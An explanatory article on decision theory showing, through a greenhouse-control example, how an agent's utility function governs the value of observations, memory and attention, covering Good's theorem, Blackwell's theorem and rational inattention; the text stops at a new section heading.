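# How an Agent's Utility Function Determines What It Observes, Attends To and Remembers

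## Agents, observations and memory: the basic model

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a robot. Few agents observe everything relevant to their choices, and no agent that anyone can build remembers everything it has observed. Agents are therefore selective in what they observe, how closely they process it and what they remember, whether or not a designer planned it.

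Decision theory has a standard account of how an agent should select what to observe, attend to and remember. The agent has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, and it acts to maximise the expected value of that number. To such an agent, an observation is ordinarily worth only as much as it adds to the agent's decisions. Two agents with different utility functions can therefore have good reason to keep different things from the same experience, even if their sensors and probabilities are the same.

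### A greenhouse at noon

One example of an agent is a program that runs a greenhouse. At noon it receives two readings. One shows whether there will be frost tonight, which has probability 0.2. The other shows whether the price of tomatoes will be high tomorrow, which has probability 0.5. The two events are independent, and both readings are accurate. In the evening, after the display has gone blank, the program decides whether to heat the greenhouse and whether to sell its stored tomatoes today or tomorrow.

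Heating costs 1 and prevents all damage. A frost without heating costs 10. These are the consequences for the crop:

| | Frost tonight | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | −1 | −1 |
| Do not heat | −10 | 0 |

The tomatoes fetch 4 today. Tomorrow they fetch 6 or 2, depending on the price:

| | High price tomorrow | Low price tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Sell today | 4 | 4 |
| Sell tomorrow | 6 | 2 |

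The same program can have one of three utility functions. The "keeper" counts only the crop, the "trader" counts only the sale, and the "owner" counts the sum of the two.

The frost reading changes what the keeper should do. With frost coming, heating (−1) beats not heating (−10), and without frost, not heating (0) beats heating (−1). The price does not appear in the keeper's table, so even a perfectly accurate price reading could not change the decision. The trader should wait if the price is high and sell at once if it is low, whatever the weather. Both agents receive the same two readings at noon, but if each can remember only one until evening, the keeper should remember the frost reading and the trader the price.

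The owner can use both readings. If it has room for only one yes-or-no record, it must choose what to record, and the best record is not a copy of either reading. Settling such cases requires a value for each reading, found by comparing the expected utility of the best decisions with and without it.

### States, observations and beliefs

The state of the world, $s$, is everything about the world that matters to the outcome. The greenhouse has four states: frost with a high price (probability 0.1), frost with a low price (0.1), no frost with a high price (0.4) and no frost with a low price (0.4). An observation, $o$, is what the agent's sensors or inputs deliver at one time. The noon observation happens to reveal the whole state, but the evening observation is a blank display that reveals nothing, even though the state has not changed. In this example, an action, $a$, consists of one decision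 about heating and one about selling. The utility function $u(s,a)$ assigns a number to each combination of state and action.

A belief, $b$, is the agent's probability distribution over states, given what it has observed. The agent maximises expected utility if it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_s b(s)\,u(s,a).$$

The agent uses Bayesian updating to revise its belief after an observation. It multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the program saw only the frost reading, and it showed frost, the probabilities of the two frostless states would drop to zero and those of the two frosty states would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 each.

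Most agents decide more than once, and their actions change the state. The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by six things: a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, and three functions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected immediate gain from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The utility of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually discounted. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that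 the agent learns about the state only through its observations.

In a POMDP the belief update has to allow for movement as well as evidence:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front weights that prediction by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

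Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with four cells in a row. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in cells 1, 2 and 4. It tries to go east and does not see the goal. Cell 2 gets 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, from the case in which the agent began in cell 1. Cell 4 also gets 0.3, from the case in which it began there and hit the wall. Cell 1 gets 0.067, from two kinds of failed move. The remaining third falls on the goal, which the observation rules out. After rescaling, the belief in cells 1, 2 and 4 is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the agent tries to go east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The two observations were the same, but the agent learned a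 good deal about where it is by combining them with its actions.

An agent without memory could not do this, because it would have to act on its latest observation alone. In the corridor, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same, and in the greenhouse it would make the same two decisions every evening of the year.

### Why an unlimited agent has nothing to select

Suppose an agent can sense, compute and store as much as it likes without reducing its utility. It can then keep its entire history of observations and actions, a condition that game theorists call perfect recall. A complete record can never lower the highest expected utility the agent can achieve, because the agent can ignore the extra information and act as it would with a shorter record. This assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows and that the utility function doesn't count the agent's own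 beliefs.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, a summary that lets the agent decide as well as it could with the full history. Once the agent has this belief, further data about the past cannot raise its expected reward.

The formula for updating that belief uses the old belief, the transition function and the observation function, but not the reward function. With unlimited memory, the keeper, the trader and the owner could all store both readings. Their memories would then be identical, and their utility functions would affect only what they did next. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction for agents that learn from an endless stream of data. An agent with unlimited computation and memory can remember everything and perform perfect Bayesian inference, whereas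 a limited agent in a changing world can benefit from forgetting.

Agents face several limits, one of which is that sensing can use resources. A robot that stops to ask the way arrives later and uses more energy. In a POMDP, asking is another action, evaluated by its total effect on expected reward. The utility function therefore affects whether the robot asks, even if memory uses no resources, because it determines whether the answer is worth the delay.

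Processing information also takes resources. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, identify two problems with the exact belief. Updating it takes heavy computation, often too much for the small processors built into robots. It also requires a correct model of how the world behaves, which an agent that is still learning does not have.

Storage is the clearest case, because an agent's history grows with every step while its memory has a fixed size. Summarizing the history only partly solves this. An agent that predicts the next toss of a coin can do well by storing just the average of past tosses, but *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes that the number of possible averages grows with the number of tosses. A fixed-size memory eventually cannot store the average exactly.

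What the agent does carry from past observations into a later decision is its memory state, $m$. Sinha and Mahajan describe it by an update rule and a decision rule, which in the notation used here are

$$m_{t+1} = \phi(m_t, o_{t+1}, a_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(m_t).$$

The rule $\phi$ computes the new memory state from the old one, the latest observation and the latest action. Anything that $\phi$ drops is lost permanently, because the agent has no other record of its past. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent as one that updates its memory in this way and has a finite number of states. Here the state includes everything the agent stores, both learned parameters and records of events, so the definition covers any agent program that runs without access to random numbers.

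With $K$ memory states an agent can hold at most $\log_2 K$ bits. The greenhouse program needs four memory states to keep both readings. If it has only two, $\phi$ must assign the four possible noons to two memory states, so by evening the program can't distinguish some noons that differed. The selection problem for storage is to choose which histories may share a memory state. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), a paper on the memory of language-model agents, uses the same setup, with $K$ memory states and an encoder that assigns each history to one of them. It measures the harm by decision loss, the utility an agent loses by deciding from its memory state instead of its full history. The greenhouse program suffers such a loss if its two memory states record the price, but none if they record the frost, even though it has then discarded half of what it saw.

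According to *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), restricting an agent to finite memory makes the problem of finding a policy decidable by an algorithm, but the resulting policy may be suboptimal.

### Where the utility function sits

A program may contain its utility function as a table of numbers that it consults whenever it compares actions, or the function may only be the standard by which the designer judges the program. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian take the second arrangement as basic. They define utility over histories of the world's states and treat it as "external to the agent and its environment". Some agents represent the function internally, but none has to.

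Their reason for taking this view lies in the cost of thought. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given its observations, and in any environment of interest no real program can do so, because the calculation takes time and the world does not wait. Russell and Subramanian therefore move the maximisation from actions to programs. For a machine $M$, which can run the programs in a set $\mathcal{L}_M$, and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, the bounded-optimal program is

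$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $V$ is the expected utility of the histories that the program brings about. They give the example of chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. Only finitely many programs fit into the machine, so at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which.

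This maximisation also covers how a program uses its memory. Suppose a greenhouse program has two rules: at noon, copy the frost reading into the one available bit; in the evening, heat if the bit is set. The program doesn't represent costs, probabilities or the tomatoes, but it is the best program possible by the keeper's utility function, because it heats on exactly the nights when heating has the higher expected utility. A more elaborate program that stored the keeper's table and calculated expected utilities would fill its one bit in the same way. Abel and colleagues likewise leave open whether the reward function is part of the agent or the reward arrives with each observation, and note that the choice makes no difference to their framework.

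So the theory applies in both cases, but it supports different conclusions about a particular machine. An agent that contains its utility function, and calculates well, can work out what to keep. If the standard is external, a designer, a training process, or the survival of the versions that did best has to fit the memory to it. Where the fit is poor, the theory still gives the size of the loss, but it does not predict what the agent will remember.

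### Measuring information in bits

To compare limits on attention and storage one needs a measure of how much an observation or a memory state carries. The usual one is mutual information, from the theory that Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), built around the problem of reproducing a message at a distance. It rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a variable $B$ that takes the value $b$ with probability $p(b)$, the entropy is

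$$H(B) = -\sum_b p(b)\log_2 p(b)$$

bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The mutual information between $B$ and another variable $C$ is the average amount by which learning $C$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$:

$$I(B;C) = H(B) - H(B \mid C).$$

Before noon, the uncertainty about frost is −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8, or about 0.72 bits. An accurate reading leaves no uncertainty, so it carries all 0.72 bits about the frost. The price is as uncertain as a coin toss, so an accurate reading of it carries 1 bit. If a faulty memory flipped the stored price one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain in the evening, so the memory state would carry about 0.53 bits about the price.

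These calculations don't use a utility function. If the damage from an unheated frost rose from 10 to 10,000, the frost reading would still carry 0.72 bits. The price reading carries more than that, even though the keeper has no use for it. Mutual information is therefore a natural measure of how much an agent takes in or holds, but the benefit has to come from the decisions that the information improves.

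## The value of an observation under a given utility function

The engineer Ronald Howard thought that bits were the wrong measure for a decision-maker. In *Information Value Theory* (1966) he noted that, if losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, Shannon's measure assigns them the same information. Howard asked instead how much more an agent could expect to gain if a clairvoyant answered one of its questions before it had to choose. He worked in money. With utility in place of money, the value of an observation $O$ to an agent with utility function $u$ is

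$$V_u(O) = \sum_o \Pr(o)\,\max_a \sum_s \Pr(s \mid o)\,u(s,a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s \Pr(s)\,u(s,a).$$

The expression before the minus sign is the expected utility of choosing after the observation. For each possible result $o$, the agent finds the action with the highest expected utility, and the formula averages these utilities, weighted by the probability of each result. The expression after the minus sign is the expected utility of the best action chosen without the observation.

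### The greenhouse readings

Without a reading, the keeper compares heating (−1) with not heating (0.2 × −10 = −2), so it heats every night. With the frost reading it heats only on the one night in five when frost is coming, and its expected utility is 0.2 × −1 = −0.2. The reading is therefore worth 0.8 to the keeper. The trader expects 4 whether it sells today or waits. With the price reading it gets 6 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 5, so the reading is worth 1.0. The expected utilities for all three agents are:

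| | Keeper | Trader | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Frost only | −0.2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Price only | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Both | −0.2 | 5 | 4.8 |

The frost reading is worth 0.8 to the owner, the price reading 1.0, and both together 1.8. If the owner can keep a copy of only one, it should keep the price reading. If its utility function counted the crop double, the frost reading would be worth 1.6 and the price reading still 1.0, so it should keep the frost reading. The frost reading is worth more whenever the crop's weight is above 1.25.

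An observation gets all of its value from the actions it changes. If the heater breaks, the keeper has only one available action, so a frost reading is worth nothing, even though it lowers the keeper's expected utility from −2 to −10. Even a one-in-a-million reading, which carries about 20 bits of surprise, is worth nothing if the best action stays the same.

An observation can be worth more when the agent is less uncertain. With a working heater, the keeper should heat whenever the probability of frost is above 0.1. If that probability were 0.5, the frost reading would provide one bit of information and be worth 0.5. At a probability of 0.1, it would provide only 0.47 bits but be worth 0.9, its highest possible value, because the keeper would be indifferent between its two actions without the reading.

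### What rescaling the utility function does

If someone adds 100 to every entry in the keeper's table, both halves of the formula rise by 100 and the value of each reading stays the same. Adding a bonus or penalty that depends only on the state, such as a fine of 50 on every frosty night, also leaves these values unchanged. Multiplying the whole table by 3 triples the value of every reading and keeps their order the same. Doubling only the crop is different because it changes how the owner trades crop against sales.

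L. J. Savage proved in 1954 that an agent's coherent preferences determine its utility function only up to an added constant and a positive multiplier (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Changing the constant or multiplier doesn't affect how one agent ranks observations, but it can affect comparisons between agents. The figures above therefore don't show that the trader needs the price more than the keeper needs the frost reading.

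To value an observation in money, analysts use the buying price, which is the most an agent should pay for it. If utility is linear in money, this equals the increase in expected utility, converted into money. For an agent that dislikes risk, the two can differ, because paying for the observation changes how much each later gain or loss matters. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* therefore advises against comparing information by the increase in expected utility when attitude to risk is important. Within one decision problem, the increase in expected utility is the right measure if the observations are free.

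### Good's theorem

None of the values in the table is negative, which follows from a theorem that philosophers came to through a puzzle about evidence. In 1957 A. J. Ayer considered a bet on a horse called Eclipse. A gambler can calculate the probability that Eclipse wins given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given everything relevant that the gambler knows. If probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, both figures are correct. Ayer asked why the gambler should then act on the figure that uses more evidence.

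The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. His answer was that an agent that maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses, and will often expect to do better. In the notation used here, his proof needs one definition:

$$g(o,a) = \sum_s \Pr(s)\,\Pr(o \mid s)\,u(s,a).$$

This is the part of action $a$'s expected utility that comes from cases where the observation would give result $o$. The proof has four steps.

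1. An agent that chooses now gets $\max_a \sum_s \Pr(s)\,u(s,a)$. The probabilities of the possible results add up to 1 in every state, so this equals $\max_a \sum_o g(o,a)$.
2. An agent that looks first, and sees $o$, gets $\max_a \sum_s \Pr(s \mid o)\,u(s,a)$. Weight this by $\Pr(o)$. By Bayes' rule $\Pr(o)\Pr(s \mid o) = \Pr(s)\Pr(o \mid s)$, so the expected utility of looking first is $\sum_o \max_a g(o,a)$.
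3. Let $a^*$ be the best action for the agent that chooses now. For each result $o$, $\max_a g(o,a)$ is at least $g(o,a^*)$, since $a^*$ is one of the actions available.
4. Adding up over results gives $\sum_o \max_a g(o,a) \ge \sum_o g(o,a^*) = \max_a \sum_o g(o,a)$. Looking first is at least as good.

The keeper's numbers make this easier to see:

| $g(o,a)$ | Heat | Do not heat |
|---|---|---|
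| Frost | −0.2 | −2 |
| No frost | −0.8 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −2 |

A keeper that doesn't look has to pick one column for every row, and the better column totals −1. A keeper that looks can pick the best entry in each row, for a total of −0.2 + 0 = −0.2. Picking row by row can't do worse than picking one column, because an agent can still pick the same column in every row.

Expected utility is the same with and without the observation only if some single action is among the best after every possible result. Torsell requires the whole set of best actions to be the same after each result, but one shared action is enough for the proof.

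Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, takes care to bring out what the proof takes for granted, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds to the list. Put together, the assumptions are these:

- The observation is free, in time and effort as well as money.
- The agent has a definite probability for each state and a utility for each combination of state and action, and its choice of action is not itself evidence about the state.
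- Looking does not alter the state. Skyrms's example of a breach is the film comedian who makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it.
- Nobody has arranged the outcomes according to a prediction of whether the agent would look or what it would choose.
- The same actions are available afterwards, and each has the same utility in each state as before. In particular, the utility function does not count what the agent knows.
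- The possible results exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent learns which one occurred and nothing else.
- The agent updates its beliefs by conditioning on the result.
- It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, by the same utility function.
- It is certain beforehand that it will do both.

Schwarz calls the theorem's unqualified conclusion "clearly false", because an agent can have good reason not to look when some of these conditions fail.

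Philosophers have weakened the conditions on learning. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain, such as a glimpse of cloth by candlelight. Skyrms goes further and drops every assumption about what sort of event changes the agent's beliefs. He still requires that the agent now trust its later probabilities, which implies that its present probability for each state equals the probability it expects, on average, to have later.

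A graph of the keeper's best expected utility against its probability of frost, $q$, shows why that is enough. The graph falls from 0 to −1 as $q$ rises from 0 to 0.1, then stays at −1 because the keeper heats. Such a graph is always convex (it never bends downwards), since it follows the highest of several straight lines, one for each action. An observation can move the belief to any of several points, whose average, weighted by their probabilities, is the old belief. On a convex graph, the average height at those points is at least the height at the old belief. An accurate frost reading moves the belief to 0 or 1. At $q = 0.2$, the straight line between those ends of the graph is at −0.2 and the graph itself is at −1, so the reading raises the keeper's expected utility by 0.8.

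The philosopher Frank Ramsey had drawn such a diagram in the 1920s, in a two-page manuscript published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Savage published a proof in 1954. Torsell also cites the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who argued for the same conclusion in 1931 with a series of bets.

Hosiasson gave two arguments, and the difference between them matters for any real agent. One assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events, and shows that more information then never lowers the bettor's actual total winnings. The other drops that assumption and shows only that the bettor's *expected* winnings, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities, do not fall. Good's theorem has this weaker form. It does not guarantee that an agent will do better on a particular night, or on average if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose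 the keeper has a frost forecast that is right 95% of the time. Following it is worth an average of 0.67 to the keeper. But on one night in a hundred the forecast misses a frost, and the keeper loses 10 by following it, when without the forecast it would have heated and lost 1.

Good also replied to those who said that Ayer had asked about using evidence already in hand, not collecting more. He suggested treating what the agent knows as a record and counting each consultation of that record as another observation. The theorem then applies to memory as well as to sensing.

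### When one signal is better for every utility function

Good's theorem compares making an observation with making none, so it can't be used to choose between two observations. If one observation were at least as valuable as the other under every utility function, a designer could build sensors and memories to favor it without knowing what the agent wants. The statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly when such a ranking exists.

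A signal, which statisticians call an experiment, is here a table of probabilities showing how likely each reading is in each state. A garbling of a signal is a new signal made by adding noise to the readings or merging them, without looking at the state again. The QuantEcon lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a small example with two states. A signal gives a low, middle or high reading with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the second. If a coin toss replaces every middle reading with "low" or "high", the new signal gives "low" with probability 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 in the first state and 0.25 in the second. No further processing can turn it back into the signal with three readings.

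According to Blackwell's theorem, signal $X$ is at least as valuable as signal $Y$ for every utility function and every prior belief exactly when $Y$ is a garbling of $X$.

If $Y$ is a garbling of $X$, then $X is worth at least as much as $Y$ under every utility function, because an agent with $X$ can add the noise itself and act as it would have with $Y$. If $Y$ is not a garbling of $X$, then $Y$ is worth more than $X$ under some utility function. To find one, we can use a game in which the agent's action is to name a reading of $Y$. With $Y$, the agent can name the reading it sees, which produces a certain joint distribution of states and actions. With $X$, it can produce only distributions that come from garbling $X$, and $Y$'s is not among them. The distributions available from $X$ form a convex set, so a flat surface separates them from $Y$'s. The equation of that surface has one coefficient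 for each combination of state and action, and these coefficients are a utility function under which $Y$ is worth more than $X$.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the easy half of the general theorem for any number of states but the hard half only for two, and left open whether the hard half held for more. Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein then proved it for signals with finitely many readings, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction. A later note, *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017), strengthens the result by showing that the equivalence holds even when the prior and the set of actions are fixed and only the utility function varies. So whenever neither of two signals is a garbling of the other, agents with the same beliefs and available actions can disagree about which is more valuable solely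 because they want different things.

Frost and price are such a pair. The two events are independent, so any output a machine produced from the price reading alone would be equally likely on frosty nights and on others. The machine therefore could not reproduce the frost reading, and for the same reason it could not reproduce the price reading from the frost reading. The disagreement between the keeper and the trader also proves this.

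Two signals about a single event can also lack a ranking that holds for every utility function. Suppose the greenhouse can have one of two frost alarms. The sensitive alarm rings on every frosty night and on half of the frost-free nights. The insensitive alarm rings on half of the frosty nights and never on frost-free nights.

| | Sensitive alarm | Insensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rings when frost is coming | 100% | 50% |
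| Rings when no frost is coming | 50% | 0% |
| Information about frost | 0.17 bits | 0.27 bits |
| Value if heating costs 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Value if heating costs 6 | 0 | 0.4 |

When heating costs 1, the keeper would heat every night without an alarm. Silence from the sensitive alarm rules out frost, so the keeper can leave the heater off and save 1 on 40% of nights. Silence from the insensitive alarm leaves the probability of frost at 0.11, just above the point at which heating is worthwhile, so the keeper heats anyway and gains nothing from the alarm. When heating costs 6, the keeper would leave the heater off without an alarm, and it needs to be fairly sure of frost before turning it on. A ring from the insensitive alarm makes it certain of frost, so it heats and saves 4 on 10% of nights. A ring from the sensitive alarm raises the probability of frost only to one third, which is too low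 to justify heating.

The insensitive alarm carries more bits of information but is useless to the keeper at the lower heating cost. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because, as QuantEcon explains, $Y$ is a garbling of $X$ exactly when $X$ leaves no more expected uncertainty than $Y$ by *every* concave measure of uncertainty, and entropy is only one such measure. A signal must therefore carry at least as many bits as another to be better for everybody, but carrying more bits is not enough.

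In most pairs of observations that an agent might choose between, neither is a garbling of the other, because the two concern different matters, as frost and price do, or are subject to different kinds of error, as the alarms are. The choice between them then depends on the utility function.

### Why values do not add up

The owner's two readings were worth 0.8 and 1.0 separately and 1.8 together. Their values add in this special case because frost and price are independent, each affects a different decision, and the owner's utility function adds the two results. If frost tended to raise the price of tomatoes, the frost reading would also help the trader, and some of its value would overlap with that of the price reading.

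Two accurate thermometers give the keeper the same information. Either one alone is worth 0.8 to the keeper, and the pair is also worth 0.8. Adding their separate values would give 1.6, twice what the pair is worth.

Two observations can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a lamp has two switches, one at each end of a corridor, and is on when the switches are in different positions. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. An agent gets 1 if it correctly guesses whether the lamp is on, and 0 if not. Seeing one switch leaves the probability that the lamp is on at one half, so seeing either switch alone is worth nothing. Seeing both raises the agent's expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

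In the same corridor, a different utility function gives the agent 1 if it points to a switch that is up. Without looking, it succeeds half the time. If it sees one switch, it can point to that switch if it is up and to the other if it is down. It then succeeds three times in four, so the observation is worth 0.25. Seeing the other switch as well adds nothing, because the agent already points to that one whenever the first is down. Under the earlier utility function, the same two observations were valuable only together.

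Some pairs of signals are complements, or substitutes, under every utility function. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, call two signals complements if, in every decision problem, each is more valuable when the other is available, and substitutes if each is less valuable. They show that one can test for either property by constructing two auxiliary signals and checking whether Blackwell's ordering ranks them. The two thermometers are substitutes by this test. The two switches are neither, as the change of utility function shows.

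The interaction is milder in Howard's own example, in which a company bids for a contract. The company does not know its cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. It should bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 0.281. Knowing the rival bid raises this by 0.281, knowing the cost raises it by only 0.010, and knowing both raises it by 0.302. The gain from knowing both is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains because a company that knows how low it must bid to win can also use its cost figure to avoid winning at a loss.

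### Choosing a set of observations

Because the values of observations don't add, an agent can't choose a set of observations by valuing each one separately and taking the most valuable. It has to value whole sets, and there are about 30 million ways to choose ten sensors from thirty.

Choosing observations greedily is a simple shortcut, but it can miss observations that are valuable only together. A greedy agent takes the single most valuable observation, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. In the corridor with the lamp, observing either switch alone is worth nothing, so the agent prefers any other observation worth even 0.01. If it has room for only two observations, it may never find the pair of switches, which is worth 0.5.

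Greedy choice works well when returns diminish, meaning that an observation never adds more to a larger set than it would have added to a smaller one inside it. This property is called submodularity. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, use it to select the variables that most reduce uncertainty in a graphical model, a network showing which variables depend directly on which. With high probability, their algorithm comes within a factor of about 0.63 of the best possible selection ($1 - 1/e$, less a margin that the user can make as small as desired). They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better constant factor unless P = NP, which would make a large class of problems easy that computer scientists believe are intractable. An agent that cares about decisions rather than reducing uncertainty can't count on the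 same guarantee, since decision value need not have diminishing returns.

Exact answers are even harder to compute. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, by the same two researchers, gives efficient algorithms for chains, in which each hidden variable depends only on the one before. The algorithms can choose either a fixed set of observations in advance or a plan in which each result determines where to look next. But the problem becomes intractable for polytrees, which are networks that branch but never form loops. Just calculating the value of a given set is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, even in one of the simplest networks in use, a single hidden cause with several independent symptoms. The formula for $V_u$ suggests why, since it requires finding the best action for every joint result, and thirty yes-or-no readings have more than a billion of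 these.

The utility function determines which set of observations is best, but that set may be hard to find. An agent with little computing power may well choose a worse set, and someone watching its choices could mistake the errors for preferences.

### Small amounts of information

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued that information often differs from most goods, which are worth most per unit when one has little of them. As *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* summarises their result, the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero under seemingly general conditions. Free information is never harmful, so unless no amount of it is useful, its marginal value must rise over some range.

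The keeper is a simple case. Give it a frost forecast that is right with the same probability on frosty and frostless nights:

| Forecast is right | Information about frost | Value to the keeper |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 bits | 0 |
| 70% | 0.08 bits | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.18 bits | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.36 bits | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0.72 bits | 0.80 |

If the forecast is right less than about 69% of the time, the probability of frost stays above 0.1 even when the forecast predicts no frost. The forecast then has no value, because the keeper heats whatever it predicts.

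The effect also occurs with more than two actions. Suppose a quantity is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent loses the square of the error in its estimate. With no information, it estimates 0 and loses 1. If a signal is right with probability $(1+x)/2$, the best estimate is $x$ or $-x$, depending on the signal. The expected loss is then $1 - x^2$, so the signal is worth $x^2$. A weak signal with $x = 0.1$ is worth only 0.01. The agent's estimate moves in proportion to $x$, but a small adjustment near the best choice makes almost no difference to expected utility.

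The trader is one exception. It starts indifferent between selling and waiting, so even weak evidence about the price is enough to settle its choice and has some value. A price forecast that is right 51% of the time is worth 0.02 to the trader, and each further percentage point of accuracy adds another 0.02.

Economists have since studied how general the result is. In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2001) point out that Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states and readings, which rules out most economic models of how much information to acquire. They give conditions that cover a wider class of models. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition on the signals alone under which the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, whatever the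 agent's preferences. If the condition fails, that information has positive marginal value for at least one payoff function.

Whether returns to information diminish depends on how one measures the amount. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural measure makes returns diminish throughout, while another almost never does. The choice of measure also matters in the keeper's table. Going from 80% to 90% accuracy adds 0.26, and so does going from 90% to 100%, but the second step takes about twice as many bits, so returns are constant per percentage point but fall per bit.

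The value of a small amount of information also depends on the form in which it arrives. An accurate display that works on only 2.6% of nights and is otherwise blank carries, on average, the same 0.02 bits as the weak forecast that is right 60% of the time. The forecast is worth nothing to the keeper, but the display is worth 0.02 because it can change what the keeper does on the few nights when it works.

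If accuracy has a price, the flat stretch at the start can lead to all-or-nothing choices. Suppose the keeper can buy forecast accuracy above 50% at a fixed price per percentage point. It should buy all fifty points if the price is below 0.016 a point, but buy none and heat every night if the price is higher than that.

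## What to attend to when attention is costly

Each forecast available to the greenhouse program so far had a fixed accuracy, and each alarm made fixed kinds of error, so the program could only accept or decline them. An agent that controls its own attention can also choose whether to glance at a display or study it, and can check one thing carefully while barely looking at another. The theory of rational inattention treats these choices as part of the decision. Of all the signals it could extract from its surroundings, the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of attention.

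### A price on information

In *Implications of rational inattention*, the economist Christopher Sims (2003) modelled agents whose actions could depend on observations only through a communication channel of fixed, finite capacity. In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, the agent instead gives up $\lambda$ units of utility for each nat of mutual information between the state and the signal it receives. Both models lead to the same pattern of choices in any single problem, but only in the second can the agent take in more information when more is at stake.

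Matějka and McKay justify the measure by imagining an agent that learns by asking yes-or-no questions. It can ask any such question, and each one lowers its utility by the same amount. The expected number of questions it needs is then proportional to the reduction in entropy.

The agent's choice of signal looks hard, because there are infinitely many signals. One observation simplifies it. If two different readings both led the keeper to turn on the heater, the keeper would be paying to tell apart two situations that it treats alike. The best signal therefore has only one reading for each action the agent ever takes, and the agent can choose directly how likely each action should be in each state. Writing $P(a \mid s)$ for that probability and $P(a)$ for its average over states, the problem is to maximise

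$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\sum_a P(a \mid s)\,u(s,a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s \Pr(s)\sum_a P(a \mid s)\ln\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a)}.$$

The second sum is the mutual information between state and action, in nats. Making action $a$ slightly more likely in state $s$ brings in utility at the rate $u(s,a)$ and adds to the attention cost at the rate $\lambda \ln [P(a \mid s)/P(a)]$. At the best plan, the difference between these must be the same for every action the agent uses in that state. Otherwise it could gain by moving probability from one action to another. Solving for $P(a \mid s)$ gives Matějka and McKay's choice rule:

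$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{P(a)\,e^{u(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{u(s,b)/\lambda}}.$$

The agent starts from its average probability of taking each action, $P(a)$, then shifts towards the actions that are better in the actual state. A lower $\lambda$ makes the shift stronger. The agent also chooses these average probabilities to maximise $\sum_s \Pr(s) \ln \sum_a P(a)\,e^{u(s,a)/\lambda}$.

### The keeper at different prices

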